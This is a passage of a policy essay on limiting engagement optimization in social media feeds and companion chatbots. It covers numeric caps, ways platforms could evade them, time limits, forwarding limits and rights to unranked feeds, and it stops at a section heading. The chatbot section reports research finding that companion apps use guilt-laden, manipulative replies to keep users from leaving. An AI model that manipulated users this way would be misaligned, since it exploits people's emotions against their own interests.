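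TikTok rates the risk that remains after its safeguards as medium. Isola points out that TikTok based that rating partly on how many videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that stay up, so counting removals is no way to tell whether a user still gets a fifth video in a row on the same theme. A numerical rule would be easier to test. If the rule allowed at most two videos about dieting in any 20 consecutive videos, anyone with a phone could check it by counting. Someone would still have to define "dieting", and if the definition included videos about recovery from an eating disorder, the rule would limit those too.

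Choosing at random among good-enough items limits how hard a feed optimizes without changing what it optimizes for. Unlike a limit on repetition, this requires no list of sensitive themes. In the housing example, though, it helps less than the rules that address the actual fault, because the opinion piece still comes first half the time.

### What happened when Facebook changed its weights

Facebook has tried several of these changes. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive consumption. A few weeks later he told investors that earlier changes, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day.

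In 2021, the Wall Street Journal described internal documents showing how Facebook scored interactions under the new target. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a substantial comment or reshare 30. Facebook wanted to reward conversation, but its researchers found that misinformation and hostile material were unusually common among reshared posts. Some political parties told the company that the change had pushed them towards harsher messages.

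The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had once weighted the "angry" reaction five times as heavily as a like, then cut that weight in steps until it reached zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

The results were less clear for limits on whole topics. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped using predicted chains of reshares and comments to boost civic and health posts. According to the Journal's documents, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change to other topics if it would materially reduce interactions. The company later cut back political content more widely. The Journal reported in 2023 that established news publishers lost more views than outlets that users trusted less, and that complaints about misinformation rose.

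Journalists reported these findings from the company's own tests, which outsiders cannot rerun. The findings show that the same kind of rule can help in one case and backfire in another. The "angry" reaction was a narrow signal with a known fault, but predicted comments and shares on political posts carried both good and bad information, and the ranking lost both.

### The case for a better target

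The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds Model Bill*, a draft for American state legislatures, focuses on what a feed maximizes. A platform that ranks items using personal data would have to set its recommender system, by default, to maximize at least one measure of "long-term user value". The bill defines this as outcomes that match users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". The platform would have to learn these preferences from users' settings, searches, ratings and survey answers, or from predictions of how they would answer a survey. It could not use likes, comments or viewing time as evidence of them. Users could still switch to a different feed.

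An earlier, milder draft, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, would have required platforms to offer adults this kind of feed as an option and to make it the default only for minors. If a platform knew too little about a minor to build one, it would have had to provide a feed that used no personal data.

The model bill would also require platforms to disclose their recommender systems and the inputs to each, with the weights sorted into four groups by importance. Once a year, platforms would publish the objectives and metrics they use to judge the teams that design the ranking. The earlier draft explains that a platform may track thousands of other metrics, and publishing them all would hide the few it uses to decide what to launch. The bill would also make the twelve-month holdout compulsory.

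The four groups would give outsiders a rough picture of the target. A platform with 20 signals, five in each group, could multiply its largest weight by ten and publish the same lists. The groupings would also depend on how importance is defined. On X, sorting by the size of the weight would put reports in the top group, while sorting by average effect would rank likes above reports because likes are far more common. The bill leaves such details to rules that a state's attorney general would write.

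An outsider who knows the exact weights in a platform's scoring formula still cannot tell how hard the platform optimizes without knowing what it does with the scores. For example, one ranker could always show the top-scoring post while another using the same formula draws at random from the top quarter.

In *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026), the Knight-Georgetown Institute mainly argues that lawmakers have been offering people a false choice between engagement-driven feeds and chronological or non-personalized ones, because a platform could rank by long-term value instead. The housing example supports this up to a point. Removing replies gives the resident the post she would prefer every time, while random choice gives it to her half the time. Pursuing the wrong target less strongly is therefore a poor substitute for using the right one when it is available.

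But under the bill, platforms would still be maximizing a proxy, although a better one. A platform could survey a small share of its users, train a model to predict their answers and rank everybody's feed by the predictions. That model would serve the same purpose as the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and the platform could over-optimize it in the same way. For example, people might rate self-improvement videos highly in surveys but never act on the advice. Milli, Carroll and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on Twitter, where ranking by users' stated preferences reduced angry and hostile posts but risked reinforcing echo chambers.

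Facebook's 2018 change shows that a metric chosen as an improvement can still be gamed. Its designers meant interactions to be a better target than time spent, but publishers and politicians soon learned how to provoke interactions.

Another weakness of the bill is that each platform chooses its own measures of long-term value. Users could sue for $5,000 per user per violation, or $5 billion per violation for a platform with a million users in a state. To limit that liability, a platform might well choose a measure it can easily show to be rising over one that is closer to what people want but harder to improve. The bill's independent auditors would check the reported results but would have no power to reject the measure.

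A law could combine the two approaches by requiring a better default and limiting how hard the platform optimizes for it. A better proxy would justify a looser limit, since the platform could normally optimize harder before true value started to fall.

### A literal cap

A limit on strength could take the following form:

*For each position in a personalized feed, the platform shall draw a post at random, with equal probability, from the highest-scoring quarter of the candidates.*

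This rule is a quantilizer with q = 1/4, so its KL divergence from a purely random draw is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. If the feed shows 35 of 2,000 candidates, a post in the top 500 has a 7% chance of appearing, compared with 1.75% under a purely random draw.

The rule would severely restrict most platforms. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 35 of 2,000 candidates average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while random draws from the top quarter average about 1.3. A platform following the rule would therefore lose roughly half of the gain in score from full ranking.

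The cap would also fail to prevent a rabbit hole. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 candidates concern weight loss and the user's history puts all of them in the top quarter. They then fill seven of the 35 positions on average, instead of fewer than two. If 500 of the candidates concern weight loss, they can fill the whole feed without breaking the rule. This could easily happen, because feeds find many of their candidates by searching for items that resemble what the user has watched. The platform would need to limit repetition as well.

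The phrase "for each position" also matters. If the rule let the platform draw 35 posts and then sort them by score, the best of the 35 would go first. This would raise the KL divergence to about 4 nats for the first position, where people pay most attention. The rule also needs a provision for small pools, since a quarter of three posts is less than one.

### Moving the optimization upstream

The word "candidates" leaves the most serious gap. A platform subject to the cap could leave the final draw random but optimize harder at the earlier stage, when it gathers posts for scoring.

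Suppose a platform picks 2,000 of a million available posts by predicted engagement. Relative to a random draw from all million, this first step has a KL divergence of log 500, or 6.2 nats. The capped draw adds 1.4, for a total of 7.6. An uncapped ranker that took the best of 2,000 random posts would reach about 6.6 nats, so the platform could obey the cap and still optimize harder than that ranker.

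Padding the pool would be cruder. A platform that wants to show 35 particular posts could add 105 that nobody would like, making 140 candidates. The top quarter would then be exactly the 35 it wanted, and the random draw would only change their order.

A regulator could close both gaps by measuring from the full set of a million posts, but the limit would then ruin the feed. Most of those posts are in the wrong language or don't interest the user, and a limit of log 4 would force the platform to draw from the best 250,000. The platform therefore has to do some selection before the limit applies.

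One compromise would let the gathering stage use only a post's age and what the user has chosen, such as accounts, languages and topics. Any step that uses predicted behavior would count towards the limit. A platform could still reintroduce the same pressure by labeling topics with a model it had trained on viewing time.

### What an inspector would need to see

To check the cap, an inspector would need a random sample of feed requests. For each request, the platform would have to supply the posts available at the start, the posts left after each stage, the scores, and the final order shown on screen. Published code and weights would not be enough, because the limit applies to the posts the system actually selected.

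The final draw would be simple to check, because half of the posts shown should come from the higher-scoring half of the eligible quarter. Over 2,500 positions, or about 70 feeds of 35 posts, a fair draw would stay within a percentage point or two of 50%. If a platform favored its highest-scoring posts enough to reach 55%, the result would be five standard deviations above the expected share. The inspector would also have to compare the logs with what appeared on real users' screens, since a platform could keep accurate-looking records of a draw it never used.

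The sample has to include every group of users, because a limit can apply to most people but not to others. Martin recounts an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok withheld the changes from a control group of about 10% of its users. An average across all users could look acceptable even though this group did not have the changes. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022, was in the control group. He had been watching videos about sadness and suicide.

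With TikTok, the Commission instead spent two and a half years building its own testing methods, obtaining internal documents and data, and analyzing about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. One official told reporters that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The Commission keeps its methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, but this secrecy also makes the methods hard for outsiders to assess.

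Tests of this kind are well suited to rules about what a feed shows. An investigator can set up two accounts, press "not interested" on the same videos in both, linger on similar videos afterwards in only one, and compare what each account is shown next. The same test could not establish whether a ranker had moved 1.4 or 7.6 nats from its baseline, because an outsider sees only the posts the ranker selected, not the pool it selected them from. A limit on repetition is therefore easier to enforce from outside than a limit on the ranker's distance from its baseline, though the latter is closer to the theory.

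### Rebuilding a banned signal

A platform can evade a ban on maximizing viewing time by combining other signals into a substitute. People tend to like, finish, replay and share the videos they watch for longest, so these signals carry much of the same information.

If k permitted signals each have a correlation of ρ with the banned one, and a correlation of c with one another, then the best weighted combination of them has a correlation R with the banned signal, where

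R² = kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)c)

With three permitted signals, ρ = 0.6 and c = 0.3, R² is 1.08 / 1.6, or about 0.68, so R is 0.82. None of the signals closely matches viewing time on its own, but on bell-curve assumptions, choosing videos by the three combined would achieve 82% of the increase in viewing time that choosing by the banned signal would. With five such signals, the figure is 90%.

If managers judge a ranking team by time spent on the app, the team will try many sets of weights and keep those that raise it. The weights will gradually come to favour the best available substitute for viewing time, even if the formula never mentions viewing time and nobody at the platform intends this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposal to publish team metrics would help, because a banned signal that remains a team's goal is likely to influence the ranking again.

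"Disabling viewing time as a signal" could also mean several things. A platform might drop predicted viewing time from the final formula but still feed each user's viewing history into the network that predicts likes. It might remove the history too, but still use viewing time to pick the videos that enter the candidate pool. Or it might stop using viewing time anywhere in the system, but still judge new versions by how long people stay. The strictest reading of the Commission's demand would prohibit all four uses, and the loosest would prohibit only the use of predicted viewing time in the final formula.

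An inspector could look for a rebuilt signal by checking whether the feed still favors videos with unusually long viewing times, compared with a baseline that does not rank by engagement. A positive result would not prove evasion, because people also spend longer on videos they sincerely want. The evidence would be stronger if the effect persisted for videos that users had asked to see less of.

The definition of expressed preferences in Minnesota Statutes (2024) does not count comments and reshares as explicit preferences, since people also comment on and share posts they think are bad. A platform in Minnesota therefore cannot present engagement as preference when it describes how it takes account of what users want.

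### Numbers in existing laws and bills

Minnesota also came closest to enacting a numeric limit, although it applied to users rather than to the ranker. The Minnesota Legislature's *HF 4400* (2024) would have required platforms to limit how many messages, comments, reactions and posts an account could direct at others each day. An account less than 30 days old would have been limited to the median for accounts on the platform. The limit for every other account would have been two standard deviations above the median, and if an account exceeded it, the platform would have had to at least reduce that account's effect on other users.

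The reason, according to *Bill Summary H.F. 4400* (Hopkins, 2024), was that a small minority of very active accounts, often newly created "burner" accounts, can dominate discussion. Such limits restrict what goes into a feed. They would make a chronological or random baseline less vulnerable to flooding, but the ranker could still promote whatever remained as strongly as before.

The formula could set limits too high or too low. If 99 accounts in 100 post twice a day and the other posts 500 times, the standard deviation is about 50 and the limit is about 101 posts, so the heaviest user has raised it to about 50 times what everyone else posts. If more than half of all accounts send no messages on a typical day, the median is zero and a new account could send none.

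The text of HF 4400 did address the ranker. It would have barred platforms from maximizing engagement by promoting content unrelated to a user's expressed preferences. Users who opted in to extra protection could also have stopped the platform from optimizing for more time than they said they wanted to spend. In *Testimony in Opposition to Minnesota HF 4400*, Withrow urged legislators to reject the bill, partly on free-expression grounds.

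The bill died after its second reading in March 2024 (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024), but the legislature passed an act of the same name that year (Minnesota Legislature, *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act*, 2024). The enacted law's disclosure section (Minnesota Statutes, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms*, 2025) lets platforms set their own numerical limits, but they must publish the most interactions they allow an account per hour, day, week and month. They must also explain how they weigh users' preferences and judgments of quality against other signals, and describe the results of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. Those results would help a regulator who later wanted to set a limit, because they show what happened when a platform changed its ranking.

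The Minnesota Legislature's 2026 law, *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, bans feeds that use the personal information of children aged 15 and under to select posts for them. It sets no intermediate level of ranking strength.

Alabama's House Bill 171 would have made platforms publish the combined weights of their inputs. The Knight-Georgetown Institute called this the strongest measure of its kind it knew of in the United States. The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026).

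The European Commission proposed a KIDS Act in September 2026 that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. Its effect will depend heavily on how "solely" is interpreted, because a literal reading would allow a formula that gave 99% of its weight to engagement and 1% to survey answers.

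None of these measures limits how far a ranker may move from a baseline, and neither does the DSA, which requires each platform to assess its own risks and choose its own safeguards. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok and argues that this leaves regulators to prove a breach without a clear standard. Dittmer wants binding design standards and a requirement that companies supply specific evidence that they comply. A numerical cap would be one such standard, though regulators would first have to agree on the baseline and obtain the records needed to check compliance.

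## Ceilings on time, notifications, continuous play and forwarding

Lawmakers have written several caps on minutes of use, perhaps because an inspector can check them with little more than a clock, while checking a cap on ranking strength requires logs that the platform holds. Time caps and related limits leave the ranker, its weights and its pool of candidates unchanged. They restrict either how much attention the ranker can gain, such as an hour a day, or the features that help it gain more, such as night-time alerts and videos that start automatically.

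### Stops, defaults, reminders and missing features

Suppose the resident who read about the housing plan has now been scrolling for an hour. Under a hard stop, the app closes until tomorrow. Under a default she can lift, it closes unless she changes a setting or types a code. With a reminder, the app suggests a break, and she dismisses the suggestion with a tap. If the law has removed autoplay and infinite scroll, the feed has been ending every few minutes and she has had to start each video herself, but nothing more happens at the hour.

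Only the hard stop sets a maximum, because it blocks use after 60 minutes no matter the score. The other designs make it slightly harder to continue, and their effect depends on how much harder.

| Rule | Limit | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, mini accounts | One hour a day | Ages 13 and 14 | Proposed September 2026 |
| EU KIDS Act, Article 9 | No autoplay or endless feed without meaningful breaks | Under 18 | Proposed September 2026 |
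| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | Off switch for addictive features | Adults | Proposed November 2026 |
| Virginia SB 854 | One hour a day per app, unless a parent changes it | Under 16 | Took effect January 2026; a court then blocked it |
| China's online game rules | One hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays | Under 18 | In force since 2021 |
| California SB 243 | Break reminder every three hours | Minors using companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 |

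### Europe's two proposals

In February 2026, nine months before its finding on rabbit holes, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's combination of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a personalized recommender breached the DSA. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the Commission relied on Article 34 because it believed TikTok had not properly assessed and reduced the risks of these features. The Commission also said TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss. TikTok rejected the findings.

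The DSA does not mention addictive design by name. DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* explains that the closest reference is in a recital about interfaces that may stimulate behavioral addictions, and recitals only guide interpretation. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act would be the first EU laws to use the term in their binding provisions.

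The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026 would let children aged 3 to 12 watch only child-friendly video services, through a parent's account and for up to an hour a day in total, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*. At 13 and 14, children could use social media only through a "mini account" that a parent sets up, and the service would have to limit their contacts and cap their screen time at an hour a day (Smalley (2026), *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, summarizing the Commission's press release). From 15, teenagers could open their own accounts.

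The proposal's limits on features would apply until users turn 18. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes Article 9 as forbidding social media and video platforms to operate in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. The article lists autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications meant to pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and schemes in which users lose benefits if they stay away. The proposal would also ban push notifications during sleeping hours, much as New York restricts overnight alerts from personalized feeds. The effect of the rule on autoplay and endless feeds would depend heavily on what counts as a "meaningful" break, since a pause every ten minutes would have a very different effect from one every two hours.

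Parliament and the member states must still approve the act. If they do, companies that break it could be fined up to 6% of global annual sales. But a ceiling for 13-year-olds works only if the platform can identify which users are 13. Smalley reports that 61% of Australian children aged 12 to 15 still accessed accounts on major platforms despite the country's ban on accounts for under-16s.

Adults would get weaker protection. Under Article 17 of the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, companies would mainly have to let them turn off features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) lists autoplay, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, rewards for daily streaks, and AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep the user talking.

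Consumer law has traditionally concerned purchases, and scrolling does not involve a purchase. The proposal therefore counts continued use of a service as a "transactional decision", according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). A separate article bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, so a company could not lawfully hide the off switch deep in its menus. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which is a short time to redesign so many interfaces.

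### Virginia and China

Virginia's SB 854 requires social media companies to limit users under 16 to one hour a day on each app by default. Parents can raise or lower the limit. NetChoice, a trade association for large technology companies, sued in November 2025, arguing that the law restricts lawful speech. A federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in February 2026.

The law's design makes it vulnerable to that argument. Its one-hour limit treats time a teenager spends reading news in chronological order the same as time she spends on videos that a ranker selected to keep her watching. A state that wants to restrain optimization would find it easier to justify a limit on only the optimized part of the app. The law also applies the limit to each app separately, so a teenager with five apps has five hours.

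China's first ceilings were for games. From November 2019, minors could play online games for up to 90 minutes on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In August 2021 the government cut this to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, weekends and holidays, with real-name registration to enforce it. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, has limited users under 14 to 40 minutes a day since September 2021. Children get round these rules by borrowing or renting adults' accounts.

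### Chatbots

A companion chatbot plays the part of a friend or partner. Its developer can optimize it for long conversations and frequent visits, even though it has no list of posts to rank.

The early American laws rely on reminders. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companion chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. For users the operator knows to be minors, California's SB 243 adds a suggestion to take a break at the same interval. A child who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every night would never see the suggestion. An earlier draft of SB 243 would also have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique slot machines use, but legislators removed that part.

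Washington State's HB 2225, enacted in 2026, targets the optimization itself. For minors, it shortens the interval between reminders to an hour and bans "manipulative engagement techniques", which include pretending to be lonely or hurt when the user wants to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps and found manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, in 37% of them. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of anger and curiosity rather than enjoyment. These extra minutes raise the metric, but users would rather have spent them elsewhere, so they would lose very little from a ban on the tactic.

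Europe's KIDS Act combines several of these approaches and would turn chatbots off by default for minors. Roeingh (2026) reports in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that Article 14 would forbid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and that a chatbot built into a social network or game could not start automatically or appear prominently. By default, chatbots also could not reuse what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.

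The memory rule comes closer than any other chatbot rule to limiting optimization strength. A chatbot that starts afresh each day cannot learn over weeks which approach brings a particular child back, so it can depart from ordinary behavior only as far as the information in one conversation allows. The safety exception is necessary because a chatbot with no access to last night's talk of suicide may miss a warning. The exception also means that the operator keeps the records and decides when safety justifies using them.

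Roeingh doubts that anyone can test reliably for dependency. A companion that remembers a lonely child, tells her it missed her and invites her back may never send a message that is objectionable on its own. He also notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover training. A developer could comply with the memory rule and still train the underlying model to favor replies that keep people talking, which would build the same pressure into every conversation from the start.

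### What the trials found

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, who can enter a passcode to continue. When TikTok tested the limit on teenagers, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to badly redacted documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported the results in 2024. According to the same documents, TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether press coverage improved public trust in the company.

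Limits that people set for themselves did better. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave a randomly chosen group from about 2,000 American smartphone users an app for setting daily limits on other apps. Changes to the limits took effect the next day. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A different group received money to cut their use for three weeks and continued to use these apps less after the payments stopped. The economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

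The day's delay probably explains part of the difference. A teenager facing a passcode has to decide at the moment when she most wants to continue, whereas people in the experiment could decide the day before. They had also volunteered for a study of phone use and chose limits that suited them, so a legal limit on everyone could work less well.

Two other trials imposed the limit from outside:

- Thai, Davis and colleagues (2023) asked half of 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25, all with symptoms of anxiety or depression, to keep social media to an hour a day for three weeks. They averaged 78 minutes, compared with 188 in the control group, and felt better about their weight and appearance.
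- Castelo and colleagues (2025) had 467 adults block mobile internet on their phones for two weeks, leaving calls, texts and computers available. Attention, mental health and well-being improved on average, although only about a quarter of participants kept the block on for most of the period.

Participants in both trials knew which group they were in and reported most of the outcomes themselves, which tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is. They also limited their use more or less alone, while their friends stayed online. A trial planned in Bradford, England, avoids that problem by giving whole school year groups a one-hour limit and an overnight curfew.

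There is less evidence about removing features. Schaffner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned some of 76 American Netflix users to switch off autoplay, and those users watched less each day and in shorter sessions. Without autoplay, a feed of 20-second videos would stop far more often than Netflix does, so the effect might be larger, or users might get used to swiping and stop noticing the breaks.

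The most discouraging evidence concerns the largest intervention, China's rules of November 2019. Zendle and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 7 billion hours of play on 2.4 billion game accounts in China, before and after the rules. They counted play as heavy if it exceeded four hours a day on six days of the week. After the rules, accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week, a difference the researchers had decided in advance to treat as too small to matter.

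The study rules out a visible effect on heavy gaming overall, which is roughly the effect promised in the public debate. It does not show that the rules failed with children, because the data did not separate minors from adults. If few heavy players were minors, a large fall among them might not show in the total. The study also predates the much stricter limits of 2021.

### Forwarding limits

WhatsApp's private chats have no ranked feed, so the optimization comes from people who write messages designed to spread. In 2018 WhatsApp began to limit how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, and in January 2019 it set the limit at five worldwide. It reported that forwarding fell by 25%. In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards, and within weeks the number of these messages had dropped by 70%. The 70%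 figure is the company's own before-and-after comparison from the first months of the pandemic, with no control group, but a drop that large is hard to explain by anything else.

Whether a limit stops a message or merely slows it depends on how many new forwarders each forwarder creates:

new forwarders = chats per forward × readers per chat × share of readers who forward

Suppose people forward messages to individual friends, and one reader in ten passes a message on. Someone who forwards it to 20 chats creates two more forwarders on average, so the message keeps spreading to more people. A limit of five chats cuts that average to half a forwarder, and the message soon dies out.

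The result changes when people forward messages to groups. If each chat is a group of 250 people and only 1% of readers forward the message, five chats give 12.5 new forwarders and one chat still gives 2.5. Starting from one person, it takes six rounds of forwarding to reach a million forwarders with five chats, and 16 rounds with one. This matches a 2019 simulation by de Freitas Melo and colleagues, based on data from public WhatsApp groups, in which the five-chat limit caused substantial delays but could not stop highly viral content. A delay is useful if fact-checkers or the police can act in the meantime.

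Unlike a cap on minutes, the forwarding limit has the most effect on the messages that spread most, and it does not restrict ordinary conversation. It works without anyone reading the messages, which matters on an encrypted service. However, it restricts flood warnings as well as rumors, and a determined user can forward the same message again to another chat.

### What happens inside the permitted hour

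The main objection to a time ceiling is that it doesn't limit how strongly a platform optimizes within the hour. The platform still shows the highest-scoring post first, and with only 60 minutes to sell, it may try even harder to get more out of each one.

How a time limit affects a platform's incentives depends on how the platform earns money. Suppose one user would spend 70 minutes a day on a calm feed and 110 on an infuriating one. Without a limit, a platform that maximizes time picks the infuriating feed. With a hard limit of 60 minutes, the user spends 60 minutes on either feed, so the platform has no reason to prefer the infuriating one. The limit changes nothing for a second user who would spend 30 minutes on the calm feed and 45 on the infuriating one, because both times are below it.

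But platforms mostly sell advertisements rather than time. If the furious feed makes people scroll faster, so that they see three advertisements a minute instead of two, it shows 180 in the permitted hour while the calm feed shows 120, and the platform still prefers the furious feed. The ceiling therefore weakens the incentive to lengthen heavy users' visits but not the incentive to earn more from each minute.

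The effect of a time ceiling can also be measured in KL divergence, which adds up across posts if the ranker chooses each one separately. Drawing at random from the top quarter of candidates gives a divergence of 1.4 nats per post. At 200 posts an hour, three hours of use a day comes to 840 nats, and a one-hour limit reduces that to 280. To get back to 840, the platform would have to raise the divergence to 4.2 nats per post, which means drawing from the top 1.5% of candidates. A ceiling on time therefore limits the total pressure on a person, as long as something else limits the pressure per post.

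Most commercial rankers already show posts from the very top of their lists, so they have little room to select more strictly. To make each minute more intense, a platform would mainly have to change what it scores, for example by giving more weight to advertisement clicks or purchases. That change would be visible in published weights. The trials can't show whether platforms would make it, because a time limit on a few hundred people gives a platform no reason to retune its ranking, although a law covering every 13-year-old in Europe might.

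A ceiling can also suit the platform. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, model a user whose interest runs down with use and recovers with rest. Good recommendations build up her habit at a rate β and it fades at a rate α. Her interest recovers at a rate γ, and use depletes it at a rate δ. If the system answers a share p of her requests with a suggestion to take a break, her requests settle at a rate of

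(γ/δ) × u × (1 − (α/β) × u), where u = 1/(1 − p)

Breaks raise this rate whenever β is more than twice α. When β is four times α, the rate without breaks is 0.75 × γ/δ. The best policy answers half of all requests with a break, which raises the rate by a third, to γ/δ.

However, half of those requests now bring up no content, so the number of items she sees falls by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5 in the same units. A platform that measures success by visits would adopt breaks on its own, but one that sells an advertisement beside each video would lose revenue. Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method only on simulated users built from two real datasets.

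Facebook has seen a similar effect with notifications. Meta's analytics team reported in 2022 that it had sent a group of users only the most important ones. Visits fell at first, but after about a year these users were visiting at least as often as before. A team that judged the change after two weeks would have abandoned it. This weakens the claim that notification limits must seriously harm platforms, though an average across all users is weak evidence about the effect of limiting teenagers' notifications at night.

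### Off switch or off by default

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn off attention-maximizing features by default for everyone but decided against it, partly out of concern about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, criticizes the decision in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She argues that an off switch leaves users to defend themselves against features that companies continually test on them. She expects a repeat of what happened with cookie banners, when companies made refusal tedious and critics then blamed the law.

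She also cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure excludes everyone who opposed action, and people who answer consultations are not typical users, so it is better evidence of what supporters of a law want than of what the public wants.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, rejects the whole category. In ITIF (2026), its European technology chief, Patrick Grady, says that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. He is right that the definition is loose. But Allcott and colleagues found that many people use their phones more than they want to and will use a tool that stops them,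 which is reason enough to offer a switch even without a diagnosis.

A limit should not be imposed on people who like autoplay without good reason. Whether autoplay should start on or off depends on how many users would change the setting. Suppose autoplay adds 20 minutes to everyone's day. If it starts on and 5% of users turn it off, average use falls by one minute. If it starts off and half of users turn it on, average use falls by ten. The users who find the off switch are probably those who want it most, so the simple average understates its value to them. But the switch may not help people with the least self-control, who may never open the settings menu.

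TikTok's passcode shows that a default achieves little if people can lift it in a few seconds. A company could comply with an off-by-default rule and still display a large "turn on autoplay" button and a prompt every evening. The Digital Fairness Act's blacklist of manipulative designs would forbid repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and that ban may matter as much as the default. Domínguez de Olazábal also warns that companies will cite the off switch as a defense when regulators accuse them of manipulation, and she wants the final text to rule out that defense.

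A compromise would use the delay from the experiment by Allcott and colleagues. Features could be on by default, but a user who switched them off could not turn them back on until the next day. People who want autoplay would still have it, and those who don't would be unable to reverse their decision at the moment when they are most likely to.

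## Legal rights to a feed without engagement ranking

Lawmakers can also choose between an off switch and an off-by-default rule for the ranking itself. Some laws give people the right to a feed that is not tailored to them, and others forbid platforms from giving children a tailored one. Both kinds of law replace the ranker with another way of ordering posts, which may or may not be a safe baseline.

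### An option, a default or a ban

A resident who keeps seeing furious opinion pieces about housing might prefer a chronological feed. If the law only requires platforms to offer one, the platform keeps ranking her feed until she finds the setting to turn ranking off. If the law makes the chronological feed the default, she gets a ranked feed only if she asks for it. If the law bans ranked feeds for under-16s and she is 14, the platform can't give her one even if she asks.

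As with autoplay, an option to turn off engagement ranking does little for people who never open the settings menu. If the unranked feed is the default, a platform can keep prompting users to switch. Banning ranked feeds for children avoids both problems, but it also takes the ranked feed away from children it suits, and the platform has to find out how old its users are.

| Rule | Form | Whom it covers | Status |
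|---|---|---|---|
| EU DSA, Article 38 | Option | Users of very large platforms | In force |
| China's algorithm rules, Article 17 | Option | All users | In force since March 2022 |
| Italian Senate bill | Default | All users | Presented April 2026 |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Ban unless a parent consents | Under 18 | Rules take effect 25 January 2027 |
| California SB 976 | Ban unless a parent consents | Under 18 | Enforceable while a court challenge continues |
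| California AB 1709 | Ban | Under 16 | Signed September 2026 |

Australia's proposal falls between an option and a default. *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a right to switch off recommendations, along with a non-algorithmic default. *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a duty to prompt users to switch ranking off. A prompt would offer every user the choice at least once, so its effect would depend heavily on its wording and how often it appeared.

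Senators from the opposition Democratic Party proposed the Italian bill. According to *Italian bill proposes curbs on social media addiction* (Vagnoni, 2026), it would require platforms to stop profiling users by default and would hold them responsible for how they design their recommender systems. Its sponsor hopes for support from other parties, but the governing coalition made no immediate comment. Ireland's Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill reached the lower house of parliament on 22 January 2026, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists it as under deliberation. The DSA is an obstacle to both bills because it harmonizes platforms' duties across the EU and leaves member states little room for stricter ones.

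### A non-profiled feed can still maximize engagement

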